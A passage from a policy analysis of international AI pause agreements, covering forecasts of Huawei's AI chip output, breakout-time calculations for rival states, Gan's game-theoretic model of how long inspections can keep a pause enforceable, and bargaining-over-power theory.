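| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis expects | About 1% in 2028 |
| Epoch AI, extreme smuggling | Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11% in 2028 |
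| Epoch AI, optimistic | China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, 30% of them for HBM | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output, reached in 2030 |

Most forecasts of China's AI chip production in 2025 appear to have been too low. In mid-2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete 200,000 to 300,000, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000, a figure McGuire had included only as an aggressive case. The forecasters probably underestimated Huawei's foreign supplies more than China's factories. TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, and a teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC processors and South Korean memory.

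McGuire's forecast of Huawei's share has been more accurate. Its aggressive case put the share at 4% for 2026, and Epoch AI's latest estimate is just under 4%, although Epoch expects 1.5 million chips rather than 2 million. McGuire also calculated the effect of Nvidia selling China three million H200s in 2026, but actual sales have been far lower.

Huawei is more optimistic. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that the company brought forward its schedule for new chips in September. But a faster release schedule doesn't supply more memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei plans to release its first Ascend chip with two vertically stacked layers of processor circuits that year, which would fit in more transistors without better lithography.

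Satellite images give an independent check. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They used the rooftop cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, and assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time. They estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% as many as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, so a treaty inspector would want to check the chips on site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, after another building opens.

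### Falling behind while getting closer to breakout

Comparisons of Huawei's chip output with Nvidia's are useful for guessing who would win an open race, but they could mislead anyone judging an agreement. If a treaty forbids a particular capability, the computing power needed to reach it doesn't increase when the other side buys more chips, so a country can get closer to a successful breakout even while falling further behind its rival every year.

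This example uses McGuire's aggressive case and assumes that a breakout takes 24 million chip-months of work, as in the earlier examples. It counts only the chips Huawei makes from 2025 onwards and assumes that none fail.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Nvidia's output | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| H100-equivalents made that year | 0.61 million | 1.26 million | 2 million |
| Total by year-end | 0.61 million | 1.87 million | 3.87 million |
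| Breakout time at year-end | 39 months | 13 months | 6 months |

Huawei's share falls by more than half, but by the end of 2027 a rival that needs 7 months to detect a violation and respond would still be too late. These dates are too early because Huawei will probably make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, not 1.26 million. Even if annual output stayed at 880,000, the total would pass the danger point of 3.4 million before the end of 2029.

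At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could take only about seven hours to complete the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow. Huawei's less mature software might make the run take several times longer, but that would still be only a day or two. Colossus 2 is 14 times as large as Horinger, but the difference hardly matters for a limit that low.

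### Do export controls speed up Chinese production?

Controls on finished chips give Chinese manufacturers a protected market. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year, and thinks trade restrictions sped up China's move towards self-sufficiency. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (2026) similarly attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and the push for self-reliance.

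Controls may also improve Chinese software. Labs that can't get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's Ascends work, and Epoch AI suggests that the problems they find could help Huawei fix its programming tools. DeepSeek abandoned an attempt to train a model on Ascends, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, but there have since been signs of progress. The delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train new ones.

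The argument that export controls slow China rests on equipment and memory. Without EUV machines, SMIC can only make less dense chips, and without foreign HBM, Huawei can't finish as many of them. Epoch AI concludes that controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete. McGuire goes further and treats Huawei's falling share as evidence that the controls are working.

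A 90% market share is weak evidence that controls have raised production. Chinese companies could reach that share without making more chips if Nvidia stopped selling in China. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so it has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). More demand can't raise its output this year if it has no memory for the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that many Chinese companies still push for Nvidia hardware, especially for training.

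The protected market could matter more in the long run, because it gives Chinese companies money and a reason to build factories. According to James, China's toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in two other kinds of chipmaking equipment, though the toolmakers might have grown without the controls. China was developing its own chips well before the controls began, and Beijing has also restricted Nvidia imports. McGuire thought these restrictions were almost certainly a tactic to win approval for better chips. If so, it is odd that Beijing kept discouraging imports after Washington approved the H200.

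I think controls on tools and memory clearly reduce Chinese output in the 2020s, while controls on finished chips may increase it in the 2030s.

 An agreement signed today would have to survive both periods.

### A five-year projection for two parties

To see how chip failures, imports and domestic output combine, take two parties in roughly the positions of the United States and China. Their agreement limits training but lets both go on acquiring chips for other work. Each party's stock changes like this:

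stock next year = surviving share × stock this year + imports + domestic output

The stronger party starts with 18 million H100-equivalents and the weaker one with 2 million. This ratio of 9 to 1 comes from Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, while Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). The other assumptions are:

- The stronger party loses 1% of its chips a year. It adds 15 million H100-equivalents in the first year, from all sources, and 50% more in each year after that.
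- The weaker party loses 10% a year and imports 300,000, including smuggled chips. It makes 500,000 in the first year, 1 million in the second, and 50% more in each year after that.
- A breakout takes four months of preparation, which extra chips can't shorten, plus 16 million chip-months of computing. Detection takes 4 months and response takes 3.

The growth rates are fairly cautious. Nvidia alone will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. The weaker party's output in the second year matches Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

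| End of year | Stronger party's stock | Weaker party's stock | Ratio | Weaker party's breakout time | Breakout margin against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 million | 2 million | 9 to 1 | 12 months | 5 months |
| 1 | 32.8 million | 2.6 million | 13 to 1 | 10.2 months | 3.2 months |
| 2 | 55 million | 3.6 million | 15 to 1 | 8.4 months | 1.4 months |
| 3 | 88.2 million | 5.1 million | 17 to 1 | 7.2 months | 0.2 months |
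| 4 | 137.9 million | 7.1 million | 19 to 1 | 6.2 months | −0.8 months |
| 5 | 212.5 million | 10.1 million | 21 to 1 | 5.6 months | −1.4 months |

The stronger party can reasonably see itself as the declining one. At signing it could catch its rival with five months to spare, but in the fourth year it loses that ability. Its large stock of chips doesn't solve the problem, because if it discovered a violation after four months and then began its own breakout, it would need another four months just to prepare, and the violator would already have finished.

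The weaker party can just as reasonably think it is the one in decline. From the start, the stronger party's breakout time is under five months, which is too short for the weaker party to stop it. The weaker party is also falling further behind, from a ninth of its rival's computing capacity to less than a twentieth. Parrack argues that a lead in computing increasingly becomes a lead in research speed and in the number of AI workers a country can deploy. If competition continues after the first dangerous model, the weaker party would rather compete now than in five years.

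When the margin disappears depends mostly on domestic output. If the weaker party imported nothing, the margin would last only about half a year longer, but if a memory shortage held its chip production at 500,000 a year, the margin would last for all five years. A drafter with limited time should therefore study CXMT's memory factories before the smuggling routes.

Exports have a much larger effect if the stronger party sells its best chips freely. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it approved exports of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China, it would gain less than 4 times as much.

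In Powell's model the rising party makes the concessions, but here both governments could expect to receive them. Chips are the obvious concession to offer the weaker party, but keeping the ratio at 9 to 1 would take about 13.5 million extra H100-equivalents by the fifth year. That would cut the weaker party's breakout time to 4.7 months and considerably increase the stronger party's fears.

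## Calculating how long a pause stays enforceable

A pause would stop companies from training stronger models, but it might not stop them from buying chips. If they kept buying, a party that cheated in the second year would have more computing power to cheat with than one that cheated in the first. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long an agreement could last under these conditions. Gan considers a leader and a follower who both stop improving their AI while their computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind. In the main example, the two could sustain a pause through month 18.9, about half of the planned 36 months.

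Gan's figures describe a scenario, and several are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The method is more useful than the date it produces, because negotiators can put in their own numbers.

### How a follower catches a leader who has stopped

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Suppose diffusion closes a fixed share s of the remaining gap each month, while the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a. If the leader stops when the gap is G, then

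catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ s, where u = sG ÷ a

The ratio u compares the two sources of progress when the leader stops. The raw lead is the time the follower would need to catch up at its initial speed, G ÷ (a + sG).

Catching up takes longer than the raw lead because the follower runs out of ideas to copy. With a gap of 1, s = 0.1325 and a = 0.034, the follower would close the gap in 6 months if it kept its initial speed. But it needs 12 months because it slows down, covering 16% of the original gap in the first month and less than 4% in the last, when it depends almost entirely on its own research.

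In this example, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share; Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a follower four to eight months behind would need roughly 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. With a 12-month catch-up time, the share is 94% if the raw lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

If the point of the pause is to stop the follower from secretly overtaking, the catch-up time is the follower's breakout time. It shrinks during the pause because the follower's own research gets faster. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing used for research doubles its pace, and in the example computing capacity quadruples every year. A secret programme launched one year into the pause would therefore do its own research twice as fast as one launched at the start, and one launched after two years would do it four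 times as fast. With those values of a, the simple formula gives catch-up times of about 8.2 and 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as the follower's AI improves, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Breakout margin, with 4 months to detect and 3 to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 5 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.6 months |
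| 24 | 5.74 months | −1.3 months |

A fixed standard for how quickly inspectors must find violations would therefore become too lax as the pause went on. At the start, finding a violation within ten months would be soon enough, provided the leader could restart at once. If the violation began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors found it.

During the pause, the AI that both sides can see does not change, so the follower remains exactly as far behind as on the day it signed. But its hidden ability to break out grows with its stock of chips. Negotiators who checked on the pause by comparing the two countries' best models would not detect this growth. In Powell's model, by contrast, bargaining power visibly shifts from one party to the other, and the declining party can react.

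### Enough inspection to deter, at a price both will pay

Faster inspection could make up for a shorter catch-up time, but inspection costs money. Gan asks when deterring cheating would require more inspection than the parties would pay for.

Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the strategic prize at 4. If both pause or both develop stronger AI, they split the prize. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one does and 40% if neither does. Developing stronger AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

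| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Break out while the rival does nothing | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Do nothing while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. So both race, and each gets a payoff of 1.0 when both could have had 2.5.

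Now suppose inspectors find a violation at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they miss it throughout a response window of w months is e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the honest party restarts its own programme and both get the payoff from racing. Cheating is not worthwhile if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires e^(−mw) to be no more than 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.68. Taking logarithms gives the least inspection that deters cheating:

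m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Gan calls the 0.383 the breakout temptation. Its general formula is log[(breakout payoff − race payoff) ÷ (pause payoff − race payoff)].

The other limit is what the parties will pay. Each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and inspection costs each of them 27 for every unit of m. They will accept at most

m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556

The two limits meet when the response window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. In Gan's main example, the leader can restart immediately, so the window equals the catch-up time, which falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9.

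| Months into the pause | Response window | Inspection needed | Most they will pay for | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 0.0556 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.0556 | No |

In month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying for the inspections would leave each party with 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing.

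A pause can be enforceable by Gan's test for deterrence and still look reckless to a defence ministry. At the minimum m that passes this test, inspectors catch only 32% of breakouts in time, and the other 68% succeed. Cheating is then unattractive on average, but a government worried about its survival may want better odds. Holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10% at the start of the pause would require an m of about 0.19, more than three times the most either party would pay. Even at that maximum, inspectors would catch slightly less than half of breakouts.

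Meeting both limits doesn't guarantee a pause either. If each country expects the other to race, racing remains the best reply.

### What moves the date

Gan varied the inputs to see how far the last supportable month would shift.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Cannot start |
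| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing as the leader and copies nothing | Cannot start |
| Leader would get 55% of the prize in a race | 10.8 |
| Leader would get 45% | 25.7 |
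| Leader's own breakout time shrinks too | 12.4 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The pause ends about four months earlier for each month the leader takes to restart. With the three-month response time assumed in the earlier examples, it would last only until about month 7.

Cheaper inspection lets the pause hold longer. At half the cost, it can hold until month 31.8, when the follower no longer has time to overtake the leader before the scheduled restart.

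Rivals have less time to react to each other when the gap between them is smaller. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader, and more chips make it faster. If it had the same computing capacity as the leader, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. Offering the weaker party chips as a concession would therefore shorten the pause.

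If the two countries are exactly equal, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead on the first day, so how long the pause can hold depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed progress, the pause can't start at Gan's baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, the pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

When the leader expects to win more of the prize in a race, it would also get a larger share under the pause. The follower then gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to cheat.

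Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. Both countries promise to do as much safety research as the leader does, and inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Cutting the 10% in the payoff table by the same proportion gives 6.8%. Pausing is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and both parties will pay more for inspections. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the pause can hold until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of inspection by more than 27%.

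### A race too dangerous to restart

Inspections deter cheating only if the honest party would respond. In the main example it would, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from doing nothing. Restarting recovers its half of the prize if both survive, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. But restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and a greater risk of losing everything, which lowers its payoff by another 0.2.

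The risks in that example are much lower than in Gan's own simulation, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the expected value of half the prize is only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone. The leader would rather let the follower overtake than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection will deter it.

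Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, which makes the threat to restart one more credible. In the simulation, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4 at the baseline cost of inspection. During the first six months, the parties would need another penalty for cheating, such as sanctions.

Gan also tried a scenario with a safer race, in which the chance of catastrophe is only 28%. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the parties gain so little by pausing that they will pay for inspections only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if inspections cost half as much. In Powell's test, fear of a race made a deal sturdier because it gave the parties more to lose by leaving. In Gan's model, greater fear helps only up to the point at which nobody would dare to restart in response.

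### How far to trust the 18.9 months

The payoffs are the weakest part of the calculation. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan values control at 4, but neither 2 nor 8 is obviously less reasonable. If control is worth 8, the critical window rises to about 8.9 months and the pause ends around month 11. If it is worth 2, a breakout is worth no more than the pause, and the parties don't need inspectors.

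The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But if the leader waits out the full 36 months and restarts on schedule, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and at the same level of capability its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. Overtaking would therefore matter only if the follower could use a brief lead to do something important, such as disabling the leader's data centres. If winning meant reaching that final milestone first, the breakout would fail and the leader could safely ignore it.

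Gan solves for each review period separately, with its own payoffs, and the parties don't look ahead to the next one. Real governments could both calculate that inspections would stop being worthwhile in month 19, and one of them might prefer to leave in month 15. The possibility of renewal could help, since a country that expects many more years of cooperation has more to lose by cheating now. Gan also leaves out false alarms, which could start a race by mistake, and the secrets a country gives away when it lets inspectors in.

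The growth rate is easier to check. Computing capacity that doubles every six months quadruples each year, but the weaker party's stock grew by only about 38% a year in the five-year, two-party projection above. At 38% growth, the catch-up time given by the simple formula takes roughly six years to fall to the critical 6.89 months. If the stock didn't grow, the catch-up time would never fall that far unless something else improved.

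### Better algorithms

Gan assumes that both countries' AI stays as it was at the start of the pause, so only extra computing power can speed up a secret programme launched later. But researchers might keep finding better algorithms during a pause.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a given result takes about a sixth of the computing it took the year before. The paper combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold, and concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing to keep detecting the same kind of model.

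At either rate, a pause would soon become unenforceable. Suppose a breakout takes 12 months, all of it limited by computing power, and the other side needs 7 months to detect it and respond. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after half a year a breakout would take only 7 months, even with no new chips. If they improve sixfold a year, the breakout time would drop to 7 months in less than four months.

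The result is slightly less drastic in Gan's model, because extra computing speeds up research less than proportionally. One case in the table has computing capacity doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year. Fourfold growth in chips and a fourfold improvement in algorithms each year would have about the same effect, if the two are interchangeable. The pause would then end around month 11 instead of month 19.

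Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that algorithms now account for much of the progress at the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published some of the company's training data on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower their computing threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations.

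Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that labs pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A limit based on loss alone would miss a lot of improvement in capability. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. A pause that capped only pretraining could push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

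### Would a pause slow algorithmic progress?

A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, because finding and testing new algorithms takes computing and a pause would restrict how companies use theirs. Many algorithms also work better in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company's new model might need about 3.3 times less computing than its old methods would need for the same result. At the previous year's scale, the same new methods might have saved only 2.5 times. If a pause kept training runs small, companies would miss the extra saving, though Davidson expects the effect to be modest.

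Deciding which research to stop is harder. Companies would still want to make their existing models cheaper to run, and safety researchers would still run experiments. Either group could discover a way to train models more efficiently. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting borderline work as capabilities research and ignoring work that uses very little computing. The second rule is sensible for pacing companies, because their progress depends on large experiments, but it would be risky in a long pause if AI systems became good enough to find better algorithms with small ones.

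The rate that matters during a pause is how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls. This differs somewhat from the rate companies care about, since a violator doesn't have to improve on the best model in the world. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* calls this catch-up progress, and its title suggests a rate many times higher than the usual estimates. The discussion there also notes that training is no longer the whole cost, since reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer questions. A violator might save on training but still need a lot of chips to run its model.

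Nobody knows how much a strict pause would slow algorithmic progress. If progress fell to a tenth of its normal pace, a threefold annual improvement would become about 12% a year. The 12-month breakout time in the example would then take almost five years to fall to 7 months, or three years if the normal rate is sixfold. At a quarter of the normal pace, the same drop would take two years at the threefold rate and a little over one at the sixfold rate. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that any such policy may have a breakdown point, where a dangerous training run becomes too small to detect.

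### Can Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A's pause, from about 2035 to 2040, appears at first to fail Gan's test badly. By the end of a five-year pause, the same equations give a catch-up time of little more than a month. The parties would then pay for enough inspection only if it cost about a sixth as much as in the main example.

That calculation assumes the follower can use its whole research programme in secret. Under Plan A, auditors would be watching the declared chips, so a secret project could use only hidden ones. The scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project assumes about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million in the world in 2029. Roughly half of the 200 million would be doing AI research. The hidden project would run at √(0.5 ÷ 100), or about 7% of full speed, under Gan's rule that research speed grows with the square root of computing, so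 it would need about 14 years to make a year's worth of normal progress.

This is close to the scenario's answer. When the deal takes full effect in 2030, companies racing freely would be about a year from superintelligence, but the hidden project doesn't reach it until about 2044. One reader asked why one year's work would take more than ten years. The authors replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it.

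The 14-year estimate assumes that the hidden project gets no help from better algorithms. But Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so the hidden project could read about every discovery. The next table counts each gain in algorithmic efficiency as extra chips. Its last column assumes that a government hid 3 million chips, the full 1.5% that Plan A estimates inspectors might fail to trace.

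| Algorithmic progress during the deal | 500,000 chips, normal rate threefold a year | 500,000 chips, normal rate sixfold | 3 million chips, normal rate threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 years | 14.1 years | 5.8 years |
| A tenth of the normal pace | 10.5 years | 9.1 years | 5.0 years |
| A quarter | 7.9 years | 6.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Half | 5.8 years | 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Normal pace | 4.0 years | 2.9 years | 2.6 years |

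A project that started in 2030 would have ten years before the pause ended. With 500,000 chips, it would fail to finish in that time only if the deal slowed algorithmic progress to about a tenth of its normal pace or less. With 3 million, it would finish early even with no algorithmic progress. This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's estimate that hiding 1.5% of the chips would leave a government more than a decade from a decisive advantage. The square-root rule may overestimate small projects' progress, or the estimate may be too optimistic.

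Plan A treats algorithms as the weak point. It would let computing capacity grow while holding back algorithmic research, because a covert project can copy an idea but not a data centre. After the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic complained that the plan does nothing to stop researchers from finding a much more efficient way to train AI. Kokotajlo replied that this was overstated, since Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, but he was open to stricter rules if governments had the will to adopt them.

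A slow hidden project also gives inspectors more time to find it. If it takes 7.9 years, as in the third row, inspectors could deter it by Gan's standard with less than a 5% chance of finding it each year. With a 25% chance each year, they would catch it about nine times in ten, and even inspections that thorough would cost less than half of what the parties in Gan's example would pay. Plan A predicts that inspectors would very probably detect a project of this size, and that by 2040 lie detectors and better verification would make them confident that none existed. Plan A is only forecasting those technologies, but if hidden chips were the only danger, a five-year pause would look fairly safe.

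The pause is much less safe if a government breaks out openly. It could expel the auditors and use all of its declared chips, which would have multiplied during the deal. Critics have called this stock of restrained computing power "dry tinder". Everyone would know about the violation at once, but if the catch-up time had fallen to about a month, a response that took three months would be too late. Because Plan A limits algorithms instead of chips, it therefore slows hidden projects but speeds up open ones.

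Anthropic's disclosure revived the argument in December. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that computing outside the monitored data centres may already be close to dangerous, and another commenter concludes that the pause could not last as long as hoped in Plan A. At the speed assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s working together would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five days. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic was describing most of its models, not necessarily the strongest, and that what matters is how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. The correction is fair, because even with a five-day final run, a hidden project would first need years of experiments to work out what to train, and those are its main difficulty.

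A sudden breakthrough could remove that difficulty. In the same debate about Plan A, one participant asked what would keep the deal stable once both governments knew of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, since each could then build it secretly. Perhaps neither would try, because both would be too afraid of losing control of the superintelligence, but the participant pointed out that this requires far more fear than signing the deal did.

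## Choosing terms that reduce the shift

Besides forecasting and reacting to shifts in power, the parties could bargain over the shifts themselves, for instance by agreeing that one side will build fewer chip factories. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved that if two states can do this freely, no shift in power leads to war between them, however large or fast.

### Trading away future power

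In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain in two periods over a territory and a stock of capabilities, such as weapons. Territory is valuable in itself, while capabilities only change the odds of winning a war in the next period. In each period, one state proposes a division of both, and the other accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps all the territory until the end.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.95 and a war costs each side 0.2. The rising state, which makes the offers, would win with probability 0.3 today and 0.7 next period. If the two can divide only the territory, the declining state has these options:

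- Fight now: 0.7 × (1 + 0.95) − 0.2 = 1.165
- Take all the territory today and face a stronger rival next period: 1 + 0.95 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 1.095

So the declining state fights. But if the rising state gives up enough weapons to keep its odds of winning at 0.3, the declining state can count on 0.95 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.475 from the next period, so it will accept 69% of the territory today. The rising state keeps 31% today and gets half next period, for a total value of 0.785, compared with 0.385 from war.

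The deal works because a state can't fight with weapons it has already scrapped. If the deal depended on a promise instead, the state could break that promise once it was stronger.

Chadefaux gives several examples of states bargaining over power. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul held the French navy to two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1951, France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The authority couldn't physically stop a member from rearming, but it could give early warning of rearmament, and it let Germany's economy grow. Chadefaux suspects such restraint is more common than it looks because states often hold back without formal negotiation, though that would be hard to prove.

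### What gets in the way

States can't trade every source of power. A country can hand over tanks but not experience or morale. Chadefaux doesn't think this matters much, because these mostly multiply the effect of material capabilities, so a state can offset them by giving up more material. For AI, the amount given up could be large. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, a party with 2 million chips would have to scrap about 1.3 million of them to keep its breakout time at 12 months.

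Third parties are another obstacle. A state that disarms to reassure one rival also weakens itself against the others, and Chadefaux shows that it may then prefer to fight. That version of the model leaves out alliances, which might solve the problem.

Leaders also have to survive domestic opposition to an agreement. In 1930, an assassin tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval treaty that the army and many right-wing politicians considered treason. Even if a leader survives, the next one may not keep the agreement. But according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can also make arms control possible.

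The most serious obstacle for AI is that the same chips provide both power and benefits. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*: states want to limit military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. A government that gives up chips to lengthen its breakout time also gives up medical research and economic growth.

### Small steps and large ones

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies concessions that make the other side stronger. In its model, two states divide a territory, and each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much it held in the previous period. If the territory is finely divisible and the odds change smoothly, there is always a demand small enough that the weaker state does better by giving in than by fighting, even though each concession invites another demand.

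If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the extra amount it can safely demand each period is

c(1 − δ)²

where c is the other side's cost of war. Suppose δ is 0.95 and a war would cost as much as four years' benefits from the whole territory. The demand is then 1% of the territory a year. If the territory had no effect on military power, the state could demand 20% at once.

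Ceding territory in small steps avoids a war, but it can still ruin the state that cedes it. If a little territory greatly changes the odds of winning a war, the concessions continue until the weaker side has almost nothing left, whereas the two states settle near an equal division if it changes the odds only slightly.

War becomes possible when a concession causes a sudden jump in the receiving state's odds of winning. Fearon's examples include a river crossing and strategic ground such as the Golan Heights. A patient state may also fight over a small concession if it can't be divided further, since even a small permanent loss adds up over time.

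In an AI agreement, even a small delivery of chips can bring the breakout margin to zero. The party with 2 million chips has a breakout time of 12 months, and its rivals need 7 months to detect a violation and respond. If it receives 250,000 chips a year and none fail, its breakout time is still 7.4 months after the fifth delivery. The sixth delivery is the same size, but it cuts the breakout time to 6.9 months, so a violation can then succeed. A schedule of small deliveries therefore needs a cap on total chips, set well below the number at which the margin reaches zero.

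Chadefaux shows that even smooth changes can again lead to war in Fearon's model when a declining state cares more about the future than a rising one does. The declining state wants a large concession now to protect its later position, but its rival values the present too much to agree. If autocracies are more patient than democracies, as Chadefaux tentatively suggests, the worst combination is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. Beijing might see a growing American lead in computing in roughly this way.

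### Terms for an AI agreement

| Term | Who must trust whom | What a party can take back | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit new chip factories | The party that stops building trusts its supplier to keep selling | Either party can resume building, but a factory takes years | A hidden factory, or a supplier that cuts off sales |
| Reduce imports as domestic output grows | The exporter trusts the buyer's production figures | Future deliveries | The buyer hides output, or outgrows its import allowance |
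| Deliver chips at signing | The supplier trusts the buyer to stay | Almost nothing | The buyer takes the chips and leaves |
| Deliver chips in instalments | The buyer trusts the supplier to keep paying | Deliveries not yet made | The last payment arrives, or chips pile up |
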